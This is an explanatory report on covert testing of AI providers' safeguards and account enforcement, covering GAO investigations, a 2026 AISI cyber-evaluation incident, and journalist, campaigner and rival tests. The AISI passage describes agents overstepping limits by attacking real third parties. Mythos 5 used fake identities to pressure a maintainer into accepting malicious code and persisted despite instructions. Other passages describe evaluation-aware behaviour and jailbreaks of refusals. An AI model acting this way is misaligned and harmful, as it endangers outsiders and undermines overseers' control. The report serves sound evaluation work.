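
Bank testers have to remove the software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained. A test of an AI provider can leave a different problem, test contamination, in which test activity enters the provider's abuse statistics, training data or police reports as if it were real.

Ten bans of test accounts barely change a total of 100,000, but they can badly distort the count for a small category. If a provider reports banning 12 accounts in a quarter for seeking help with biological weapons, and four of them were tests, the real number is eight and the published figure is 50% too high. The provider can publish a correction that gives both numbers, but it should wait until the test ends so that its reviewers don't learn that some of the accounts were fake.

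Training data is harder to correct. If testers' conversations become examples for a classifier, it may get better at recognising their scripts without getting better at catching real misusers, and the provider would then do well when the same testers came back. Generating many variations of each attack for training, as Anthropic did in its patching experiment, can make this worse. If the provider wrongly bans a control account and labels its harmless messages as misuse, the classifier may also learn to flag innocent customers.

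Once it has the list, the provider can remove these conversations and retrain the classifier, which by Anthropic's estimates should take only a few hours. It can then compare the old and new versions on real cases to see whether the test data made a difference. Removing the conversations from a large model's training data and retraining it is much more expensive, so it is better to keep recent enforcement cases out of that data until the test ends.

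If a report about a test reached the police, the provider should withdraw it in writing and ask the police to attach the withdrawal to any record they keep. It should also tell any other company that received details of the test accounts that they were part of a test. It should look for customers it banned because they shared a network or device with a tester, and restore their accounts if there was no other evidence against them.

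## Covert purchases of dangerous materials and the limits on harm

A covert test can fully measure how an AI provider responds to a prohibited act only if the tester attempts the act, and the attempt can itself do harm. The provider can delete the conversations afterward, but it can't take back an answer the tester has already read.

Testers can easily contain the harm from Victor's kind of misuse, because they don't have to send the scam messages they obtain. But a tester who obtains real help with a biological weapon has created a dangerous document that someone could steal or leak. Investigators who buy dangerous goods undercover have been working on the same problem for longer.

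### How GAO runs a covert test

GAO investigators enrolled invented people in health insurance and later tested four chatbots. In 2005, GAO created a team whose work includes covert tests. The team's head explained its procedures to Congress in Kutz (2007), *Investigative Operations*. Congress had asked for the explanation because of concerns that managers at the Transportation Security Administration were warning airport screeners about tests in advance.

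A test starts with a written request from Congress. GAO then considers whether it has the authority, whether the agency's own inspector general should do the work instead, and whether the test carries a significant risk of injuring someone or harming a business or the public. Investigators then write a plan that covers the legal issues and every step of the operation. Four people, including two from GAO's top management, review and approve the plan.

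The investigators make false documents with equipment anyone can buy, and they use only public information. This keeps the test close to what a criminal of moderate means could do. It also lets them avoid consulting anyone at the agency who might leak the plan.

During tests away from headquarters, a "cover team" of backup investigators watches from nearby. If someone uncovers the operation, the team immediately identifies everyone involved to the police. The cover team does part of a control team's job, but it belongs to the tester, so nobody at the tested agency needs to know about the test. Investigators also stop the test and alert law enforcement if they discover a weakness that poses a significant and immediate threat to public safety.

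Afterwards, GAO briefs whoever in Congress requested the test and then holds a "corrective action briefing" with the tested organisation. Officials learn that they were covertly tested, see the results and, if necessary, hear suggested remedies. The published report usually leaves out the names of the fake companies and some of the methods. If the findings concern national security, the agency checks the draft for sensitive information before publication.

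### Four tests with radioactive material

Hospitals and industry use radioactive materials that terrorists could put in a dirty bomb, which spreads them with ordinary explosives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 39 states license the buyers. GAO has tested these controls covertly four times:

| Year of report | What investigators did | How far they went |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Took radioactive material across the northern and southern borders with counterfeit papers | Completed the crossings |
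| 2007 | Obtained a genuine licence for a shell company and altered it | Stopped when sellers agreed to ship |
| 2016 | Set up three shell companies, obtained a licence for one and altered it | Stopped when sellers agreed to ship |
| 2022 | Ordered material with forged licences | Paid, waited for delivery and refused the packages |

In the 2006 test, radiation detectors at both crossings correctly raised the alarm, but the inspectors then accepted the counterfeit papers. The investigators needed real radioactive material because a detector wouldn't have reacted to a fake. Kutz reports that in a separate test, they carried simulated contraband at unguarded and unmonitored places on the northern border.

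After the 2007 test, an NRC commissioner said the agency was introducing face-to-face meetings with licence applicants (PBS, 2007). In GAO's next test, the controls worked in two of three cases, according to a passage quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’*. In the third case, a state official accepted assurances that the company would build its facilities and hire qualified staff once it had the licence (Exchange Monitor).

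GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the latest test, which went further than the previous two. Investigators sent forged licences to two American sellers, paid their invoices and had the goods shipped for collection. A delivery is stronger evidence than an agreement to ship, because the seller may still check the licence before the package leaves. An investigator inspected each shipment to confirm that it was the right one, then refused it. The shipper or the seller kept control of the material throughout. Each order was for a "category 3" quantity, enough to permanently injure someone who handled it without proper controls. The rules required sellers to confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator or through its verification system for larger quantities, but not for category 3.

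One foreign seller checked the licence with the state that had supposedly issued it, although US rules didn't require the check and the seller stood to lose the sale. The state alerted the FBI, which contacted GAO, and GAO dropped the purchase. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* counts one failed order and two successful ones, and says the public was never in danger.

GAO also wanted to test customs checks on imports, but it abandoned that part. Some foreign sellers referred the investigators to American subsidiaries, whose goods would never have crossed the border. Others didn't use the one shipper that GAO had vetted to return the material safely, a restriction that a smuggler wouldn't have faced. Howard Arp, a GAO director, made a similar point in GAO's podcast *Preventing A Dirty Bomb* (2022), saying that the team had to consider many things that a bad actor could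 ignore. Because the safety rules prevented the test, GAO learned nothing about whether customs officers would have stopped a package.

Secrecy also delays warning the people who could fix the weakness. GAO's photographs of the packages date from November 2021 and March 2022, and NRC learned of the operation in March, so GAO knew that a forged licence had worked about four months before NRC did. NRC already knew about the general weakness, because GAO had recommended in 2016 that sellers verify these licences. A covert tester who finds a serious jailbreak on day 1 of a 14-day test faces the same choice between reporting it, which ends the test early, and staying quiet, which leaves the jailbreak available to anyone else who finds it.

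The two agencies also disagreed about how serious the result was. GAO wanted NRC to require checks immediately. NRC agreed that sellers should check, but chose to require this through its ordinary rulemaking process, which would take until at least the end of 2023. It argued that GAO had looked at the consequences of a dirty bomb without properly considering how likely one was. In measuring those consequences, NRC counted immediate deaths and health effects from radiation, while GAO included evacuations and clean-up. An accident at the University of Washington, with less than a category 3 quantity, cost $156 million. Testers of AI providers can reduce such disagreements by having independent experts grade how serious each planned violation is before the test.

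### DNA by mail order

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Many of them screen their customers and check whether an order matches a dangerous toxin or pathogen. Kevin Esvelt's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these checks by ordering DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people.

Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that the FBI had approved the test and that 36 of 38 companies shipped the DNA. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research and lied about their employer. If the 38 companies were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share that would ship would be 82% to 99%. A test of four providers would give a much less precise estimate. But the test covered only one kind of customer, so it doesn't show whether a more suspicious-looking one would have had more trouble.

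The test's risk was limited because the FBI had approved it and the virus's genome had been public since federal researchers published it in 2005. But the group accepted the goods, whereas GAO's investigators had refused theirs. According to an article on the University of Nebraska Medical Center's website, the researchers received all the genetic material needed to recreate the virus. Safety then depended on how they handled it. Refusing the packages would have been safer, but the researchers couldn't then have checked that the companies had sent what they ordered.

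A company that fails such a test can object that it never agreed to the standard. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium proposes a more cooperative design in *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. DNA companies, law enforcement and biosecurity experts would advise on what to test, and a separate team would then send orders through the companies' usual channels. This would make the results harder to dismiss and more useful to the companies. However, the companies would know a test was coming and would have helped decide what it covered.

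### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, an AISI test of AI models' hacking ability affected people who were not involved in it. The incident shows that a live test can unintentionally affect third parties, although this one did not test account enforcement and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters for it.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a challenge in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. One of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a figure that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of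 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

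The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It then worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. These users were never supposed to be part of AISI's test, unlike the organisations that GAO chooses to test and then briefs on corrective action.

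Testers may take far longer than three days to notice this kind of problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, in transcripts the first search had missed.

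UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and by October it could resume most of the paused evaluations. It also moved some tests into full simulations. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), software generates the response to everything the model does, so none of its actions reach a real person.

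Simulation makes a test somewhat less realistic, as AISI found when it investigated the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated responses. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet connection was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even though when they asked it separately, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

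The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often to trust the results. They also suspected that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it realised it might be under evaluation. A simulation of account enforcement would have a more basic problem, because it would have to invent the reviewers' decisions that the test is meant to measure.

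The incident is relevant to covert tests of AI providers because running 100 accounts for two weeks is tedious, and a tester may want to hand the job to AI agents. An agent told to regain access after a ban might try to deceive support staff or take over another customer's account. Testers should restrict each agent to the provider's service, list the actions it may take and have a person watch it. These limits may make the agent less resourceful than a determined misuser, so the test could overstate how hard it is for a banned user to return.

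### Ways to limit the harm

A tester can replace a dangerous request with a proxy that looks equally serious but has a harmless answer, perhaps because it concerns an invented substance. This works only if the provider's systems react to the proxy as they would to a real request. Suppose a classifier flags half of all real requests but only a tenth of the proxies. At one request a day, it would take an average of two days to flag a real misuser and ten days to flag the tester. The provider would look five times slower than it is. A human reviewer might also notice that the substance doesn't exist and dismiss the case.

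A cooperative provider can check for this after the test by running its classifier on both real and proxy requests, without letting the model answer them. Testers can also calibrate proxies on less dangerous misuse, such as scams. They could send real scam requests from some accounts and proxy requests from others, then compare how long the provider takes to ban them. If proxies distort the time to ban by a similar amount for weapons, the difference would roughly show how much they distort the weapons test.

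Testers can also limit harm by asking for prohibited information that anyone can find in a library, since the answer would add little to what a criminal could already learn. But a provider may deliberately tolerate such requests for the same reason, and a tester could mistake this policy for a failure to detect misuse. A model might also combine scattered facts into something more useful than any of the public sources, so an expert should compare the likely answer with those sources before the test.

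**Stopping at the first success.** Testers could stop using an account once the model answers one prohibited request. This is enough to test refusals, but it makes a test of bans unreliable. Suppose a tester runs ten accounts. Six get an answer within two days, and the tester withdraws them. The other four keep trying without success, and the provider bans them all by day 5. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the surviving share is then zero, which implies that the provider would have banned all ten accounts, even though it banned none of the six that got an answer. Withdrawing only the successful accounts biases the estimate, because repeated failures may be easier to notice.

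The tester could keep the six accounts open and continue with milder violations. This would avoid collecting further dangerous answers, but the provider might respond more slowly to the milder requests. The report should therefore give the date each account switched.

**Secure handling of outputs.** Testers can encrypt the answers, limit who reads them and publish only scores. The test remains almost as realistic because the provider still sees the same account and requests, but outsiders will find the results harder to check. GAO dealt with this problem in 2022 by preparing a fuller report for officials alongside the public one. AI testers could similarly let a few independent experts inspect the answers.

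In a stricter version, software grades each answer and deletes it before anyone reads it. This is the nearest equivalent to refusing a package at the door, although the provider would still have a copy in its logs. It also makes the tester less realistic, because Victor reads what the model writes and asks for changes, and a tester who can't see the answers can't do that convincingly.

An outside ethics committee can ask who might get hurt and whether a safer test would answer the same question. It should consider people who never agreed to take part, such as reviewers, police officers and other customers. The provider may change its safeguards during the review, and everyone who reads the plan could leak it. A committee will also tend to reject the most dangerous scenarios, which would leave only tests of milder misuse.

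## The US government's covert test of four chatbots in 2026

In spring 2026, GAO investigators opened ordinary accounts with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked the chatbots for help planning attacks. The companies didn't know about the test, which ran on the same services the public uses.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, GAO-27-108814) is dated October 16 and came out on November 18. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security or damage the economy. In an interview quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, acknowledged that testing private products was a departure from the agency's usual work of reviewing government.

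Hassan asked what a misuser can get out of a chatbot, and GAO designed the test to answer that question rather than to measure how fast providers ban misusers. The information about what happened to the accounts is a useful by-product.

### How GAO ran the test

GAO picked the four platforms that people used most as of April 2026, based on a survey and US web-traffic data, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), an article by a consultant who writes about chatbot failures. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and a letter from A to D to each platform. It did not publish which letter belongs to which company.

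Random assignment prevented GAO from deliberately giving a particular company the harder scenario. It does little else here because GAO tested each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out. If Platform A's safeguards failed sooner than Platform C's, the reason could be the company, the scenario or a lucky choice of words. To separate these, GAO would have had to try both scenarios several times on every platform. Using ten accounts for each pairing of platform and scenario would take 80 accounts.

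The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. Brinsa reports that they started with free accounts, then bought subscriptions for Claude, Gemini and Grok so that they could send more prompts. He lists no paid plan for ChatGPT. Upgrading gives the provider a payment record as well as an email address. Safeguards may also differ between tiers, so the three upgraded accounts may have been under different safeguards before and after the upgrade.

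The investigators first tried prompts from published sources, including academic studies and material from NIST, but these failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, and got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common but did not publish. It's unclear whether the opening prompts made a ban more or less likely. A provider may easily recognise published test prompts, which would make the account stand out, but a reviewer might also conclude that the user was a student trying out a benchmark, and move on.

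Under GAO's stopping rule, a test ended as soon as the platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours (three eight-hour days) without it.

### What the investigators got

All four platforms refused or removed something at least once, but all still produced usable information in under 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

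GAO then checked whether the information would work. The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, looked into whether someone could obtain the suggested materials, and visited suggested locations. They didn't build anything, and for reasons of safety and time they didn't verify every step. Brinsa reports that GAO defined information as "viable" if someone could probably act on a plan based on it, so an attack based on viable information could still fail.

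The checks found mistakes, including roads in the wrong place, according to Mascaro's (2026) Associated Press report, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. An attacker who visited the site could correct an error like that, so the mistakes are only mildly reassuring.

On the web page for *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information the chatbots provided "wasn't new" but says they put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. The lack of new information matters for judging the danger. The time saving is plausible, but it is an estimate by experienced investigators, because GAO ran one test on each of the four platforms and none in which someone did the same job with a search engine.

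The expert checks matter for account enforcement mainly because they establish that the violations were serious. When researchers bought fake likes, the social platforms replied that such small purchases fell below their thresholds. An AI provider can't plausibly claim that a user planning a mass-casualty bombing falls below its threshold.

### What happened to the accounts

GAO's summary table has a single row for whether the platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account, and the answer is yes for all four. A platform that refused one prompt and a platform that closed the account would get the same tick. The breakdown below comes from Brinsa, who describes the outcomes without matching them to companies or letters:

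| Accounts | During the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| One | Safeguards triggered, then bypassed | The company suspended the account |
| Two | Safeguards triggered, then bypassed | Parts of the chat history disappeared the next day |
| One | Safeguards triggered, then bypassed | No action reported |

On this account, no company suspended an account in time to stop the investigators from getting what they wanted.

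GAO ended each test once the user got a usable answer, so the tests measured whether the provider would suspend the account before then. This is a sensible thing to measure for anyone worried about attack planning. In all four tests, the user got a usable answer before the provider suspended the account.

Four races are too few to estimate precisely how likely a company is to win. Even if all four companies had the same chance of winning, the exact 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from 0% to 60%.

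The same rule makes the test a poor measure of time to ban. Observation of all four accounts stopped within 12 working hours, about a day and a half in an office, before any ban. Suppose all four providers would ban an account like GAO's after a median of three days, with a constant chance of a ban at any moment. About 71% of such accounts would survive a day and a half, and all four would survive 25% of the time (0.71⁴). GAO's result is therefore compatible both with providers that catch this sort of user within the week and with providers that almost never do. Watching the four accounts for a few more weeks would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, and GAO kept its invented insurance applicants enrolled for months in another test.

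A late ban can still help, because carrying out a plan takes time and an attacker may come back with questions. A reviewer who reads the conversation on day 3 can also call the police, which could do far more good than closing the account.

The suspension is the only clear account enforcement in the test, and it's difficult to interpret because Brinsa doesn't say why it happened or how many days had passed. If it came the next morning, after a classifier had flagged the conversation and a reviewer had read it, the company's system worked roughly as providers say it does, but too slowly to stop this user. If it came after GAO had contacted the company, it shows how the company treats an account that someone has pointed out. The order of events matters a lot because GAO interviewed officials from all four companies.

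One ban among four accounts would in any case be consistent with an underlying ban rate anywhere between 0.6% and 81%. GAO also didn't try to open a new account after the suspension, so the test didn't measure how often banned users get back in, and we don't know whether the suspension would have delayed a real attacker by ten minutes or a week.

### The missing chat histories

Two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. According to Brinsa, GAO could not determine whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

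Three of the four companies visibly reacted to the account after the test if both deletions were deliberate, but only one did if both were errors. Statistics can't narrow that range, because it comes from not knowing whether the deletions were deliberate.

Each explanation has some support. Some monitoring, such as Anthropic's offline monitors, runs after the conversation, and a deletion the next day fits that. But a provider that had recognised a bombing plot would be expected to do more than delete part of the conversation and leave the user with a working account. Chat services also lose data for ordinary technical reasons.

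Harmless control accounts would have helped show whether an error or a safeguard made the messages disappear. GAO could have run five more accounts on each platform, opened in the same way and used just as heavily, but for recipes and homework. If some of them had also lost messages the next day, an error would be the likely cause. If none had, a safeguard would be more likely, though five accounts couldn't rule out a rare fault. Controls would also have helped show whether the company suspended GAO's account for the violations or because the account looked suspicious.

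The companies could settle the matter more easily by checking their own records, since a deliberate deletion should leave a trace of the rule or person that caused it.

Even if the deletions were deliberate, they would be an odd kind of enforcement, because the user has already had a day to copy the answers. Deleting them after that mostly keeps them from anyone else who gets into the account, and it may warn the user that the provider has noticed.

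### Three deficient answers out of 325

Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy expectations. GAO also examined ChatGPT and found that it had produced information viable for an attack.

Both can be right, because they were counting different things. OpenAI graded each response against its policy. GAO asked what a person could do with all of the responses together. An answer can be acceptable by itself and still supply a part of the plan, especially when the information is public, and a misuser doesn't need most of the answers to be bad. If each response independently had a 0.9% chance of being deficient, a user would have an even chance of getting at least one within about 75 prompts. (Failures probably cluster in practice, because someone who finds an approach that works will stick with it. That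 makes the average rate even less informative.)

OpenAI also judged the responses by its *current* expectations, presumably those in force when it wrote its reply. If its policy changed after the spring, the count doesn't show how many responses broke the rules that applied during the test.

Walsh described a similar review by a company that FedScoop doesn't name. The company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", though GAO had still got what it wanted.

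One new account received roughly 100 refusals, a third of its 300 requests, and a similar number of redirections in less than 12 hours of work. A system that reviewed the whole account rather than single requests would have had about 200 signs that the user kept returning to the same dangerous subject. If this was the company that suspended the investigators' account, that pattern may well have been the reason, though the suspension came after they had finished. If it was one of the other three, 100 refusals were not enough to get the account suspended.

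An account with 100 refusals on bombs or the power grid seems worth a reviewer's time. A provider could reasonably object that many innocent people get refusals, including novelists and teenagers who want to see what the chatbot will say, so banning everyone with 100 refusals might close many harmless accounts. But a reviewer can read the conversations before deciding.

### The companies' replies

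GAO printed letters from all four companies. Anthropic's takes up six pages of the report, OpenAI's four, Google's three and SpaceXAI's one. (SpaceXAI makes Grok.)

**Anthropic** didn't dispute that a determined tester who lies can get harmful content out of an AI system, and wrote that "we take the finding seriously", according to Mascaro. It also said that it couldn't verify GAO's findings, and it objected to the comparison between models. The objection is sound to the extent that one test per platform can't support a ranking. GAO also labeled the platforms with random letters, so readers can't rank them by name.

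Anthropic's more substantial defence, FedScoop reports, was that it uses several layers of safeguards because it expects attackers to get past any one of them. This is a good principle, and account enforcement is one of the layers that should catch a user who has worn down the model's refusals. But it has to act before the user has finished, and in GAO's four tests it didn't. The tests may have raised flags that GAO couldn't see, but if so, nobody acted on them in time.

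All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models and that "we continue to improve our models". SpaceXAI said that it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release. Along with its count of responses, OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains".

The companies have probably improved their chatbots since GAO tested them. They replace their models every few months, so people now use different products from the ones GAO tested, and a newer model may well refuse requests that its predecessor answered. But a new model is much weaker evidence of better account enforcement, because different systems and people do that work. It doesn't shorten the reviewers' queue or make it harder for a suspended user to sign up again. The companies may have improved those things too. GAO's spring results can't show whether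 they have, but repeating the test would.

ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, yet Anthropic said it couldn't verify them. A summary of findings may not be enough to locate a conversation among those of millions of users. OpenAI could evidently examine the responses, since it counted them. A company that can find the conversation can also look up when it flagged and reviewed the account, which would be better evidence about account enforcement than any count of deficient responses.

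GAO did not change its view after hearing from the companies. Walsh told reporters that the companies had described misuse as an area of concern and continuing research, but that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous". In the interview quoted by FedScoop, Walsh went further and called the products "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". This seems fair for refusals, because GAO got past them on all four platforms. It would be too strong for account enforcement, because GAO watched each account for less than two working days.

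### The response in Congress

Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI risks, Mascaro reports. "We need to act now," Hassan told reporters. In a statement, the senator called the threat "no longer theoretical" and said that unless Congress acts, someone will eventually use AI to plan and carry out a major attack.

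The test supports part of this. All four attempts produced a plan, so even with such a small sample, it is hard to argue that the safeguards of spring 2026 reliably prevented one. The likelihood of an attack also depends on things GAO didn't study, such as how many people want to commit one and how many of them lack only a plan. Hassan also said that a terrorist could get a playbook in under 12 hours. GAO's investigators did, but they are professionals who were posing as beginners, and a real beginner might need longer or give up.

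GAO's report has no recommendations section, which leaves the next step to Congress and the companies. Senators could use the hearing to fill some of the gaps with little effort. They could ask each company for the dated record of its test account, including any flags, reviews and deletions, and ask the one that suspended its account why it did. They could also ask GAO to repeat the test on current models with more accounts, keep those accounts open for several weeks after the first usable answer, and try to sign up again after every ban.

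## Undercover tests of AI services by journalists, campaigners, academics and rivals

Journalists, campaigners, academics and a rival company have also posed as customers of AI services. Like GAO, they mostly wanted to know what a chatbot would tell a vulnerable or dangerous person, so they recorded its answers in detail and said little about what happened to their accounts. The main exceptions are two tests of the alerts ChatGPT sends to parents, because an alert shows an outsider when the provider has noticed something.

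### Teenagers planning attacks

In November and December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Eight of the ten were willing to help. Claude and My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker.

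The results came out on 11 March 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the researchers created two accounts, for users in the US and Ireland, and analysed more than 700 responses. That is about four responses per scenario on each chatbot. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every exchange.

Published reports on the test do not mention enforcement, so it is unclear whether any company warned or suspended the testers. If testers used two accounts on each chatbot and split the scenarios equally, they planned nine attacks from each account within two months. A provider that looks for patterns across conversations should find nine plans easier to detect than one. A tester who was banned halfway through would have needed a new account to finish, and so would have incidentally recorded both the ban and the return to the service.

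With two accounts per company and no bans, the exact 95% interval for a company's ban rate would run from 0% to 84%.

The CNN test also collected only four responses per scenario, which shows how a chatbot responds to someone who asks a few questions and moves on. GAO's investigators kept rewording their requests for hours and got usable information from all four chatbots they tested, including Claude. Claude's good result in the CNN test is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to someone as persistent as Victor.

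In an earlier study, in 2025, the Center's researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs, extreme diets and self-injury. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning, then provided detailed, personalised plans, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The Center then repeated its questions many times and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it was still refining how the chatbot responds. The coverage does not report any enforcement or the number of accounts the researchers used.

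A ban would have been the wrong response to most of those conversations. A 13-year-old who asks about self-injury needs help, and closing the account could leave them with less. An account that stays open after such a test isn't evidence of weak enforcement, though it might be if it stayed open after nine planned attacks. Tests with vulnerable personas need a different measure of detection, such as whether the service alerts a parent.

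### Meta's tests of its rivals

The largest of these tests came from a competitor, Meta. In June 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had paid hundreds of contractors to pose as teenagers on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises the findings. Covalen, a Meta contractor, managed the project, which was called Cannes. The testers opened accounts with false ages under 18, sent prompts and images about subjects such as suicide, drugs and sex, and logged the replies in spreadsheets.

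The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that one round of testing in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still active on 21 April 2026.

Meta defended the project as safety benchmarking, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*. None of the three rivals knew about it. Their systems may still have flagged or banned the accounts, because a provider can do that without learning that an account's owner works for Meta.

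The coverage does not report any enforcement. The project's length is little evidence either way, because hundreds of contractors could keep working despite repeated bans if each could open a new account in ten minutes. If the spreadsheets also recorded when accounts stopped working, Meta may have enough data to estimate how long accounts last at three of its competitors. It would have to separate bans for prompt content from bans for false ages, shared networks or heavy use.

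A test this large can also cause a lot of test contamination. A rival that counted conversations about suicide among its teenage users would probably have counted those of Meta's contractors too. These companies had no control team, so nobody could have told a reviewer that the children were invented.

### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and get an alert if OpenAI's systems flag a high-risk conversation.

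The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports a test of what triggers these alerts. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families. Its testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent account before sending any messages. They wrote four personas in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. Each account held a conversation that was explicit about the crisis from the first few exchanges and lasted a fixed time, from under five minutes to an hour.

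No parent account received an alert. OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour.

The Institute did receive four alerts during its broader tests, in which it sent hundreds of mental-health prompts from two other accounts over several weeks. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Accounts | What the testers sent | Alerts | Delay |
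|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new free accounts | One explicit conversation each, of up to an hour | 0 | – |
| One paid account, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 | 990 prompts, 541 of which called for a crisis resource | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| One paid account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource | 2 | Both within an hour |

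OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it had told the Institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. It then added this to its help pages, which had not mentioned it before.

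The Institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusion. In a first-hand account from the Institute, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says the testers also saw failures "well beyond that window".

The Institute doesn't say how many accounts were on each side of the three-hour limit, and this matters a lot. Suppose there were 13 accounts. If alerts were active on all of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for the chance of an alert would be 0% to 25%. If alerts were active on only five, the interval would be 0% to 52%, and the result would be consistent with a system that catches half of such conversations.

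(ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. That conflict of interest would be more likely to soften the Institute's verdict than to harden it, and the verdict was "unacceptable risk".)

### What the four alerts depended on

The Institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. The results fit that explanation, but the two accounts that produced alerts were also on paid plans, unlike the new accounts, and they were in use for much longer and sent far more messages.

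The number of messages could be enough to explain the difference. Four alerts for 792 serious prompts is about one per 200. If every serious prompt had the same small chance of triggering an alert, and 13 new accounts sent 20 of them each, there would be a 27% chance of no alerts at all. (The 20 is invented, and real alerts probably depend on whole conversations.)

Testers could separate these explanations by putting all the accounts on the same plan and linking them a week in advance. They could then use half the accounts for homework and half for sensitive topics, before holding the same explicit conversation on each. If only the sensitive-topic accounts produced alerts, the accounts' earlier use would be the likely cause.

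The three-day delay is ambiguous too. The Institute counted from the first crisis-level message, but the alerts didn't identify which conversation had triggered them. The system may have missed everything on the first two days and then reacted within minutes to a message on the third. In that case, OpenAI could have met its one-hour target by its own count, even though the parent learned of the danger three days late.

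ChatGPT's replies were a poor guide to whether an alert would follow. In the Institute's tests after the launch, ChatGPT suggested a hotline, a professional or another medical resource in 74% (about 150) of its answers to 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, but the parent received two alerts. OpenAI has good reason not to send 150, since a parent would stop reading them. Still, ChatGPT can treat a message as serious without anyone outside the chat being alerted.

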